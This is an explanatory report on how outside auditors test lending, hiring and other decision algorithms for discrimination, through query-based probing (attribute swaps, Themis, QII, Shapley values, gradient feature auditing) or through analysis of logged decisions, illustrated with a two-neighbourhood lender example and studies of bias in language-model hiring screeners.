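# Auditing algorithmic decision systems from outside: probing the model or analysing its logged decisions

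## What an outside auditor can observe

An algorithmic decision system is software that turns information about a person into a score or a yes-or-no answer, which an organisation uses to decide how to treat that person. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen applicants, insurers to set prices, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. Discrimination law limits what these organisations may do with protected attributes such as race, sex or age. US employment law has long covered both disparate treatment, where an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, where a rule that never mentions the attribute still excludes a much larger share of one group than of another. An algorithm audit is a systematic check of a system against standards like these.

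Many auditors work outside the organisation that runs the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, whom the organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not. Outsiders can rarely inspect how the model works internally, but they can use two other methods. In a probing audit, the auditor chooses inputs, submits them to the model and studies the outputs. In a log audit, the auditor compares groups using recorded scores, decisions or outcomes. Only a probing audit can run before launch or on invented applicants, because a log audit needs records of people the system has already processed.

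### From application to outcome

When someone applies for a loan, they supply inputs such as income, debts and address, which the model combines into a score. The lender's decision is to approve applicants who score at or above a threshold, say 620, and refuse the rest. The outcome comes some years later, when the borrower has either repaid or defaulted.

Of these points, the decision is the easiest for an auditor to observe, because the applicant knows it too. Scores are harder to get, since the lender may not disclose them or may never have stored them. Inputs are in application files, but these often omit the protected attribute. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, point out that US credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, yet cannot require applicants to state their race. Outcomes are the least complete, because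 a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lent them the money. Researchers call data of this kind selective labels.

In real systems, unlike in the loan example, a judge or caseworker often sees the score and then makes their own decision. In fraud detection or the prediction of reoffending, a high score also counts against the person being scored, so a result that the technical literature calls "positive" can be the harmful one. In this report, a favourable decision always means the one that the person being scored would have wanted.

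### Levels of access

How much of this chain an auditor sees depends on what the organisation discloses voluntarily or what a court or public records law forces it to disclose. The levels below run from least access to most. The real cases come from *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), which classified audits by the data the auditors had.

1. Group totals only. The auditor gets counts of how many people in each group the system flagged or passed, perhaps split by how things turned out. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked from tables like this when it investigated the tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowance. It had no data on the model's inputs and could not query the model. Its figures still served in legal proceedings against the government, as evidence of indirect discrimination.
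2. Individual records with outputs. The auditor gets one row per person, with the system's score or decision and ideally the outcome. The news organisation ProPublica obtained such records through a public records request for its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.
3. Query access returning decisions. The auditor submits an input and gets back a yes or a no, without seeing how the model works inside. Much of the literature calls this black-box access.
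4. Query access returning scores. The auditor gets the number behind the answer. This is a real gain: if a change of address moves an applicant from 700 to 640 and the threshold is 620, the decision stays the same and only the score gives the change away.
5. Full access to the model. The auditor can read its parameters, follow its internal computations and retrain it.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call full access white-box and partial access to a model's internals grey-box. They treat "outside-the-box" access as a separate category, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor could have extensive documentation but no way to run the model, or the reverse. Where scores belong in this scheme is a little unclear. Casper and colleagues, like Cen and Alur, class a model's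 output probabilities as grey-box, but a credit score is a credit model's ordinary output. Dividing query access into access to decisions and access to scores avoids this ambiguity.

Some auditors have neither query access to the model nor labelled records. In 2023 the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net examined the national family allowance fund's fraud detection model under these conditions. It knew what the designers had set the model to optimise, built a replica, and tested the replica on invented typical claimants. The reliability of such findings depends on how closely the replica matches the real model.

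A higher rung on the ladder does not always include the access that lower rungs give, and this matters for most of the disagreements in this field. An auditor who can query the model but has no records can test any imaginary applicant, but cannot learn whom the lender refused last year. Records would show that, but even a million of them cannot show what would have happened to one of those people at a different address. Replay, which means running recorded inputs through the model again, with or without changes, requires both records and query access. Kristian Lum and William Isaac came close to it in 2016 with PredPol, a predictive policing system. According to Zaccour and colleagues, Lum and Isaac queried the model using police records and a synthetic population.

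In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) follows Cen and Alur in treating query access as the minimum for auditing a model, and adds that the right level of access depends on what the auditor is checking. The level needed to check for discrimination therefore depends on what auditors calculate.

### Four measures of unequal treatment

Four measures recur. D = 1 means a favourable decision, Y = 1 means a good outcome such as repayment, and S is the score. P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A that gets a favourable decision.

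The selection-rate gap, also called the statistical parity difference or demographic disparity, is a subtraction:

selection-rate gap = P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)

The impact ratio takes the same two rates and divides, with the most-selected group (here A) underneath:

impact ratio = P(D = 1 | B) / P(D = 1 | A)

The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can give quite different impressions. If a firm hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5. If it hires 90% and 72%, the difference is 18 percentage points and the ratio is 0.8. Datta, Sen and Zick used the difference in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* because the ratio becomes unstable when few people in any group succeed.

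The ratio still matters because US employment guidance uses it. Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. But a smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool atypical.

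The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability on unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. On its reading, a claimant must also show that the challenged practice caused the disparity, which a ratio alone cannot establish. In July OPM, the office that sets rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the guidelines. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared and that the change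 would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. The ratio remains easy to compute whatever happens to the rule, and some audit laws are not part of this dispute. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools for disparate impact before first use and every year after.

Both of these measures ignore whether the decisions were right. The gap in true positive rates brings that in, by looking only at people who would have turned out well:

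gap in true positive rates = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

An auditor can compare a lender's true positive rates, the share of creditworthy applicants it approved in each group. ProPublica compared both true and false positive rates in its COMPAS audit, although a "positive" in that case was a prediction of reoffending. Some auditors average the between-group gaps in the two rates to get the average odds difference.

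Calibration concerns the score. A score is calibrated across groups if it means the same thing for each:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s

If 90% of group A's borrowers with a score of 650 repay and only 80% of group B's do, the score overstates how likely group B's borrowers are to repay, relative to group A's. If the figures are reversed, it understates that likelihood. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration to show racial bias in a healthcare algorithm.

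The measures require different kinds of access. An auditor can calculate the selection-rate gap and the impact ratio from group totals. The gap in true positive rates also requires outcomes, including those of people the lender turned down, which are hard to obtain. Calibration requires scores and outcomes together. Query access alone is not enough for any of the four, because each describes a population. The auditor first has to find or invent a realistic set of people to submit.

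### Three meanings of "proxy"

The literature uses one word, "proxy", for three different things, and a reader who moves between papers can easily take one for another.

"Proxy variable" most commonly means a model input that carries information about a protected attribute, which is how Datta and colleagues define it. In their example of a moving company that screens applicants by computer, the ability to lift heavy weights is a proxy variable for sex. They also stress that an input can be associated with sex and have no effect on who gets hired, so finding a proxy variable in the data does not show that it causes a disparity.

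Chen and colleagues use "proxy model" differently, to mean a model that an auditor who does not know people's race uses to estimate it from other data. The US consumer finance regulator has used one such method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and places of residence to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. These estimates, which we call inferred group labels, are only for checking the lender's decisions, and the lender may not use them to make those decisions.

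Finally, an auditor can use a score in place of a decision. An auditor who has COMPAS scores but no court rulings may pick a cut-off and count everyone above it as someone the system classified as dangerous. This reasonably describes the scores, but using it to describe what happened to defendants requires an assumption about judges, who may follow the score closely or barely look at it. In this report, a "substitute for the decision" is a score used this way, and "proxy" alone always means a proxy variable.

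The same piece of data can have more than one of these roles. For example, a postcode may be an input to the lender's model and also the auditor's main evidence of an applicant's race.

### A lender with two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues built a small example in which this happens, and this report uses an adapted version throughout. A town has two neighbourhoods, one where everyone has a high income and one where everyone has a low income. A lender approves every applicant from the high-income neighbourhood and nobody from the low-income one. It does not collect applicants' race or use it in its model. There are 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

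| | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 70 | 30 | all approved |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 30 | 70 | all refused |

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so the true selection-rate gap is 40 points and the impact ratio is 30/70, or 0.43, far below the four-fifths threshold. Within each neighbourhood, the lender treats the two groups identically, so the whole gap comes through neighbourhood, a proxy variable. A probing audit that changed only an applicant's race would find no effect, while a log audit that guessed race from neighbourhood would report a gap of 100 points.

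The table does not include repayment, and the gap in true positive rates depends on it. Suppose that everyone in the high-income neighbourhood would repay and no one in the low-income neighbourhood would. Then the lender has approved every creditworthy applicant in both groups, and the gap is zero. Suppose instead that half of each group's applicants in the low-income neighbourhood would also repay. Group A then has 85 creditworthy applicants, of whom the lender approved 70, or 82%. Group B has 65, of whom it approved 30, or 46%, so the gap is 36 points. The lender's records are the same in both cases, because it never lent to anyone in the low-income neighbourhood.

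Researchers disagree about what an auditor needs to judge a lender like this one. Supporters of probing, including Cen and Alur, hold that query access is the least an auditor should accept, because the auditor can attribute the answers to the model alone. Supporters of log audits hold that an auditor must measure the decisions people actually received, because those people are the ones who experience discrimination. Casper and colleagues hold that inputs and outputs alone leave too much hidden, and that a rigorous audit also needs access to the model's internals and to the data and documents behind it.

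## The case for probing: change an input and compare the outputs

Suppose a lender's records show that it approved 70% of one group and 30% of another. The groups may also differ in income, debts and address, and the approval rates do not establish which of these the model acted on. An auditor with query access can find out by experiment. They submit an application, change one field, submit it again and compare the answers. Everything else stayed the same, so if the answer changed, that field caused the change. (Some models give varying answers to the same input, and the auditor then has to repeat the comparison until any difference stands out from the noise.)

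The main argument for probing is that, as Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) write in *Fairness Testing*, "Software testing offers a unique opportunity to conduct causal experiments". An auditor can change one line of a loan application and rerun the model as often as they like, but a loan officer who has already rejected the application cannot judge the altered version afresh. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that algorithms require far more specificity than human decisions usually do, and that this lets investigators probe them in additional ways.

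Records of what happened to real people are weaker evidence of cause. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) considered an audit that only collects ordinary users' searches and results. If a disadvantaged group got worse results, they point out, there could be several reasons, because the auditor neither changed anything nor randomly assigned anyone to a group.

Comparing approval rates can also miss unequal treatment. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The rates are equal, although the bank applies a different rule to each group. The rates can also be equal if a model favours purple applicants in some cases and green applicants in others.

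A probing audit doesn't require past outcomes either. Software testers normally check a program against a source of correct answers, called an "oracle". An auditor can instead check that two loan applicants who differ only in race get the same answer, without knowing whether either deserves the loan. The audit therefore avoids the problem of selective labels, where repayment is recorded only for applicants who were approved.

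An auditor can also probe a system before it goes live. In 2016 Amazon used software to decide where to offer free same-day delivery, and the software left out minority neighbourhoods, often when it included every neighbourhood around them. Politicians and residents protested, and the company reversed course within days. Galhotra and colleagues argue that a test before launch could have detected the problem. To detect it, Amazon would have needed to run its real delivery areas through the software and compare the results by race, because race was not an input and swapping it would have found nothing.

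### From paired testers to software

The method comes from civil rights work. According to Balakrishnan's *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2022), which summarises a history by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, communities ran their own discrimination tests with researchers' support in the 1940s and 1950s, before US law protected civil rights. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the in-person version, testers of different races pose as ordinary customers with matching circumstances, and the researchers compare how each is treated. Sandvig and colleagues note that any two testers differ in more than race, and that researchers who expect discrimination may subtly produce it.

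Fictitious applications on paper reduce both problems. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, some under distinctively white names and some under distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the white names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a much larger experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 points.

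Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms the same way, replacing hired testers with "sock puppets", programs that pose as users. The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of software usually concerns one company's system.

Sandvig and colleagues also explain why such tests would still be needed if the code were published. A program is unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to discriminate against people who are not white, and what it does depends on the data it receives. The discussion site Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. One of their main tactics was to probe the code by feeding data into it and looking at the results.

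### Swapping one attribute in matched pairs

The simplest probing audit copies the résumé experiments:

1. Take a real application or invent one.
2. Make a copy that differs only in the protected attribute, or in a name that signals it.
3. Submit both and record the two answers.
4. Repeat for many applications and count.

Out of n pairs, let b be the number in which only the group A version gets the favourable decision, and c the number in which only the group B version does. The auditor can summarise the counts in two ways:

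share of answers changed = (b + c) / n

net gap = (b − c) / n

If b and c are both 500 out of 10,000 pairs, the net gap is zero, yet changing the attribute changes the decision for one application in ten. Galhotra and colleagues call this share the causal discrimination score. They count an application if any other value of the attribute changes the decision, so the score also works for attributes with more than two values.

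To check whether a net gap could be chance, auditors often use McNemar's test. It ignores the pairs that got the same answer twice and looks at how lopsided the rest are:

test statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the attribute favoured neither group, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Gao and colleagues used this design to test fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, which left 24,024 complete pairs. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only the names differed. The names came from the lists of distinctively Black and white names in the two résumé experiments. The prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or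 "no" to a phone interview.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, returned "yes" for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs, and the net gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, somewhat larger than the gap Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters. Chance is an implausible explanation, since McNemar's statistic for these counts is about 186.

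None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no clear gap. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points. Its answers differed within 3,643 pairs, or 15%, so most of the differences cancelled out. Some of them may be reactions to a particular name and have little to do with race.

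Results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from developers' later training to correct models' behaviour. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023. A name swap identifies the input that changed the answer, but does not explain how the model came to respond to it.

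The result can also depend on the text around the name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, they found little bias. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

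Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Models again treated the groups differently, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the bias that the swap exposed.

Other large studies do not all agree with these. An and colleagues' *AI in hiring* (VoxDev) describes their experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models also favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a slight preference for women and for candidates who were not white. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran varied only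 names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and that none of their 36 planned comparisons held up after correction for multiple tests. It also reports that asking the model to rank candidates instead of rating them mattered about as much as changing the names.

Despite these conflicts, a controlled swap still shows cause, but only for one model given one kind of prompt. To learn how an employer's screening tool behaves, an auditor needs to probe that tool using the employer's own instructions and job descriptions.

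### Searching for discriminatory pairs automatically

In a name-swap study, the researchers decide in advance what to swap. Themis, a testing program built by Galhotra and colleagues, automates the swaps and comparisons. The auditor supplies the software to be tested, a description of valid inputs, and the desired precision. Themis then generates a random application, tries every other value of the protected attribute, and records whether any of them changes the decision. It repeats this until its estimate of how often the decision changes reaches the desired precision.

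Themis can also search for every attribute, or combination of attributes, that changes the decision in at least a set share of applications, say 75%. If changing sex alone meets that threshold, Themis can skip testing sex and race together, because every application affected by the first change is still affected by the second. Skipping these larger sets cut the number of tests 148-fold on average.

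Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on twenty programs that predicted income or credit risk. Twelve of them used methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One of the twelve, a decision tree (a model that works through a branching series of questions), was designed to prevent discrimination by sex. Changing only the applicant's sex flipped its decision for 11.27% of applications, and changing only race flipped it for 38.4%. Someone comparing only the approval rates for men and women would probably have passed this model, because those rates were just 0.52 percentage points apart.

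These percentages, however, are based on inputs that Themis picks evenly from everything the form allows, including combinations that hardly anyone would submit. To estimate how many people a system affects, an auditor should instead give Themis a realistic set of applicants. Picking from all possible inputs is better for finding hidden faults, because a combination that is rare today may turn up next year.

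### Permuting or redrawing an input

Swapping is easy when an attribute has two values, but with an input such as income, the auditor has to choose a new value. Permutation avoids this choice. The auditor shuffles one column in a table of applications so that applicants get each other's values, runs the altered table through the model, and measures how much the decisions change. Shuffling keeps the column's values but breaks their connection with the other columns. This method doesn't require true outcomes, unlike Leo Breiman's 2001 version, which measures how much less accurate the model becomes.

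Quantitative Input Influence, or QII, which Datta and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this into a general definition:

influence of input i = Q(X) − Q(X with input i redrawn at random)

X stands for the applicants with their original inputs. To redraw an input, the auditor gives each applicant a value picked at random from the whole pool and keeps their other inputs the same. Q is whatever the auditor wants to know about the decisions, such as the share of women approved or the decision for one person.

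In the moving-company example, men tend to be able to lift more than women, and the company hires more men. It is hard to tell from the company's records whether the model uses sex or lifting ability, because the two are correlated. Suppose the model approves 20% of women. The auditor gives every woman a random value for sex, and the number approved does not change. The auditor then restores the original values for sex and randomises lifting ability instead, and the hiring of women rises by 20%, which shows that the model was using lifting ability. The distinction matters in law because the company might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity, but could hardly defend a preference for men in the same way.

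To study a gap between groups, Datta and colleagues let Q be the size of the gap in selection rates. An influence of 0.1 then means that the gap shrinks by ten percentage points when the auditor redraws the input. A negative influence means that the gap grows, so the model's use of that input was narrowing it.

Datta and colleagues applied this to models they had trained themselves. In one that predicted income from US census data, marital status had more influence on the gap between men and women than sex did. In another, which predicted arrests from survey data, drug history was correlated with race, but the model's use of it reduced the racial gap, so an auditor who removed every input correlated with race would have widened the gap.

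They also compared QII with measures of association by training each model twice, once with sex as an input and once without. For one model of income, removing sex barely changed the correlation between sex and the predictions, which went from 0.218 to 0.215, and the gap between men and women rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.295. The influence of sex on the predictions fell from 0.036 to zero, as it must when a model does not receive the input. The gap changed more in some of the other models, but neither it nor the correlation reached zero in any of them. QII could therefore show whether a model used sex, which the measures of association could not do. The results also show that a model can treat men and women very differently on average without using sex as an input.

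QII, in practice a form of replay, requires more access than Themis. The auditor must control every input, see every output, and have the data the system works on, because QII redraws input values from that data.

### Inputs that act together

Redrawing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. Datta and colleagues give the example of a model that approves only people who are both old and well paid. For a young person on a low income, changing age alone or income alone makes no difference, even though the model uses both. Likewise, in more than half of the 19,537 census records they examined, no single input had any influence on the model's decision.

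Their solution is to redraw sets of inputs together and then divide the joint effect between them. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players has earned. The auditor redraws the inputs one after another and notes how much each one adds when its turn comes. The answer depends on the order, so the rule takes the average over all possible orders:

share of input i = (1/n!) × sum over all n! orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

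Here n is the number of inputs, S is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order, and v(S) is the effect of redrawing all the inputs in S.

Suppose half the population is old, half is well paid, and the two are unrelated. For the young person on a low income, redrawing only age or only income has no effect, but redrawing both gives a one-in-four chance of approval. The input redrawn first therefore adds nothing, and the one redrawn second adds 1/4. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/8.

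Datta and colleagues chose this rule because it is the only one that meets three conditions: inputs with identical effects get equal shares, the shares add up to the total effect, and an input whose contribution grows never gets a smaller share. With many inputs, there are too many orders to try, so auditors estimate the average from a random sample of them.

### What probing finds at the lender

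The lender with two neighbourhoods approves everyone from the high-income neighbourhood and nobody from the low-income one. Suppose its application form does have a field for race, which the model ignores. The auditor first redraws each applicant's race at random, then restores it and redraws neighbourhood in the same way. Half of the 200 applicants live in each neighbourhood, so after the second change every applicant has a 50% chance of approval.

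| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Influence on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants as they are | 70% | 30% | 40 points | |
| Race redrawn | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 0 |
| Neighbourhood redrawn | 50% | 50% | 0 | 40 points |

Race has no influence, and neighbourhood accounts for the whole gap. The group totals alone would show that the gap exists but not which input produces it. The lender now has a specific input to justify or remove.

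Better records would not always help. Suppose the form also includes income. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood has a high income and nobody in the other one does, so income and address match perfectly in the lender's files. No analysis of those files could show whether the model uses income or address. A lender can readily defend using income, but using address looks like redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole districts. With query access, the auditor can invent a well-paid applicant from the low-income neighbourhood, and if the model rejects that applicant, it is using the address.

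A drawback of probing is that it can test a model on people who don't exist, such as a well-paid resident of a poor district in this town. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, object that probing may require a model to judge nonsensical cases, for example pregnant men in a set of medical records. They propose a measure that uses only existing data. But such a measure can only predict how a change would affect the decision, and the lender's files contain nothing that would let it separate the effect of income from that of address. The invented applicant is also plausible, since a well-paid person from a poor district might well apply next month.

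The result also depends on how the auditor redraws inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs, describes two versions of the Shapley approach. One redraws the missing inputs independently, as QII does when it redraws one input. The other averages over people who share the inputs already known. The two versions are sure to agree only when the inputs are unrelated to each other.

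The two versions give different results for a group A applicant whom the lender approved, when the overall approval rate is 50%. Independent redrawing attributes the full 50-point difference between that rate and this applicant's certain approval to neighbourhood, and none of it to race. In the second version, knowing only that the applicant belongs to group A raises the expected approval rate to 70%, because most of group A lives in the high-income neighbourhood. Race therefore adds 20 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 10, and neighbourhood accounts for the other 40. An auditor who wants to know what the model used should redraw independently, because the second version attributes part of the decision to race for predicting it, even though the model ignores race.

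Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap between groups can never be larger than the share of answers that a swap changes, but they assume that every combination of inputs is equally common. That assumption fails in the town, where group A is concentrated in one neighbourhood and group B in the other. The gap there is 40 points, even though a swap changes no answers. The auditor found the cause only by redrawing neighbourhood as well, which was easy with one proxy variable. A real credit model may have dozens, each carrying a little information about race, and redrawing them one at a time leaves the others in place. Gradient feature auditing is meant to address this by removing information about the protected attribute from every input.

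## Removing a protected attribute together with its proxies

A lender that has dropped race from its application form can still redline by zip code, which in a segregated city carries much the same information. Adler, Falk and colleagues use this case in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) to explain indirect influence, where an attribute affects decisions through other inputs. Deleting or shuffling race would reveal nothing here, as at the lender with two neighbourhoods.

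Deleting zip code as well removes too much, because an address may also carry information that is relevant to repayment and unrelated to race, such as local house prices. If the model's predictions then get worse, the auditor cannot tell how much of the drop comes from losing information about race. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use the term "redundant encodings" for information about race that is duplicated in other variables. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts their conclusion that withholding such variables often removes criteria relevant to the decision.

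Removing a protected attribute and its proxies may not stop a model from inferring the attribute. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) tested this on the Adult Income data, US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. They removed sex, age, race and marital status, along with every input correlated above 0.35 with any of them, which left six inputs. A classifier could still predict sex from those six with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.94 before. (AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The accuracy of the best income model fell from 87.0% to 83.8%.

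### Testing whether the attribute is really gone

Gradient feature auditing, the method that Adler and colleagues propose, keeps every input but alters its values just enough to hide the protected attribute. They treat an attribute as removed when nobody can predict it from the rest of the data. Their yardstick is the balanced error rate:

balanced error rate = average, across groups, of the share of each group that a prediction gets wrong

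An ordinary error rate would be misleading here. If 95% of applicants are white, predicting "white" every time is wrong only 5% of the time, even though it uses no information about the applicant. The balanced error rate of that prediction is 50%, the average of 0% for white applicants and 100% for the other group. Guessing also gives 50% when there are two groups, so the auditor wants altered data from which no prediction of race can do noticeably better.

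To get there, the auditor brings the groups' values together:

1. Take one input, such as income, and list its values separately for each group.
2. Build a common distribution by taking, at each rank, the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the midpoint. If the person at the 80th percentile earns $60,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B, the common value is $50,000.
3. Give each person the common value for their rank within their own group. Both of these people now earn $50,000.
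4. Do the same for every other input.
5. Run the altered records through the unchanged model and see how much accuracy it loses.

influence = accuracy on the original records − accuracy on the altered records

After step 3, income no longer reveals anyone's group, but it still shows who is well off relative to others in the same group. Inputs such as occupation can't be ranked, so the auditor calculates a median share for each category and reassigns as few people as possible to reach those shares. If the protected attribute is a number, such as age, the auditor first divides it into bands.

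The auditor can also move the groups part of the way. Adler and colleagues did this in steps of a tenth and plotted accuracy at each step, which is where "gradient" comes from. Their method does not require retraining the model, which matters to an outsider, who may be able to submit altered records but cannot rebuild a lender's model. When they did retrain on the synthetic data described below, the scores were very similar.

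Adler and colleagues offer a second version, consistency, which is the share of the model's decisions that stay the same after the alteration. They introduced it because accuracy gave very noisy results on one of their datasets. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't require true outcomes, which auditors often lack.

### What the method finds at the lender

Suppose that, at the lender with two neighbourhoods, everyone in the high-income neighbourhood would repay and nobody in the low-income one would. The lender's decisions then match repayment exactly, so its accuracy is 100%. An auditor who guesses "group A" for the high-income neighbourhood and "group B" for the low-income one misclassifies 30% of each group, which is a balanced error rate of 30%.

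To hide group membership, the auditor has to give both groups the same mix of neighbourhoods. The midpoint between 70–30 and 30–70 is 50–50, so the auditor edits the data to reassign 20 members of group A to the low-income neighbourhood and 20 members of group B to the other one. The balanced error rate rises to 50%. The model now refuses 20 people who would repay and approves 20 who would not.

| Change to the records | Applicants with a new neighbourhood | Accuracy | Loss |
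|---|---|---|---|
| Race shuffled | 0 of 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Neighbourhood shuffled | about 100 of 200 | 50% | 50 points |
| Neighbourhood mix equalised | 40 of 200 | 80% | 20 points |

Shuffling neighbourhood measures everything that neighbourhood contributes to the lender's predictions. Equalising the mix of neighbourhoods across racial groups isolates the part tied to race and closes the selection-rate gap with far fewer changes.

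The loss of accuracy is a poor measure of harm, though. Suppose everyone in the low-income neighbourhood would repay. Every refusal there is then a mistake, and the lender is right about only half of its applicants. Equalising the mix makes the model refuse 20 creditworthy people from group A and approve 20 creditworthy people from group B. The new mistakes cancel out the corrections, so accuracy stays at 50% and the measured influence of race is zero, even though this is the case where the lender has the least excuse. Consistency avoids this problem, because 40 of the 200 decisions still change. But it would give the same 20 points if the lender favoured group B, and neither figure is enough to establish whether the lender has discriminated.

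The auditor needs query access and a dataset that records each person's protected attribute. Inferred group labels can badly distort the result. If the auditor guessed race from neighbourhood alone, the two groups would seem to live in entirely separate neighbourhoods, and the method would alter 100 records and give an influence of 50 points.

### Results on test data

Adler and colleagues compared their method with permutation, using software that Andreas Henelius and colleagues had published in 2014. They trained one decision tree on 6,000 synthetic items in two classes and another on the Adult Income data. In the synthetic data, input A was the item's row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A, so all three contained the same information. There was also a random input and a constant one. The tree trained on the synthetic data used only A. The table gives the share of decisions that stayed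 the same, so a lower figure means more influence.

| Input removed | Permutation | Gradient feature auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: A | 50% | 50% |
| Synthetic: B | 100% | 53% |
| Synthetic: C | 100% | 53% |
| Synthetic: random | 100% | 96% |
| Synthetic: constant | 100% | 100% |
| Adult: sex | 100% | 87% |
| Adult: race | 100% | 92% |
| Adult: education, as a category | 98% | 65% |
| Adult: education, as a number | 92% | 65% |
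| Adult: capital gain | 94% | 56% |

Permutation correctly shows that the synthetic tree reads only A. Gradient feature auditing shows that the tree also depends on the information in B and C. The difference between the methods matters most to an auditor for sex and race, where permutation finds no problem but gradient feature auditing does. Gradient feature auditing also correctly gives the two versions of education the same score.

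Small measured influences may be noise. Removing the random input changed 4% of the synthetic tree's decisions even though the tree ignores it, so the alteration must have disturbed A through chance patterns in the data. The result for capital gain is harder to explain. Its score fell to 56%, but the other inputs barely predict it, so proxy variables probably don't explain most of the drop.

The method also works poorly with weak models. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people to be classified as good or bad credit risks, accuracy moved so erratically that the ranking of inputs looked arbitrary. Ranking the inputs by consistency was steadier, with credit amount, the state of the applicant's current account and existing credits at the top for all three types of model. Partly removing some inputs raised the accuracy of a neural network trained on the Adult data.

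Results were most stable on data for 38,624 prisoners released in 1994, which the models used to predict rearrest within three years. All three types of model depended most on prior arrests, age at release and time served, and sex was among the four least influential inputs. Across the Adult, German Credit and prisoner data, the rankings had a correlation of 0.41 with rankings of direct influence. This correlation is moderate, though Adler and colleagues call it a close match, and a method that measures something other than direct influence should not match those rankings closely anyway.

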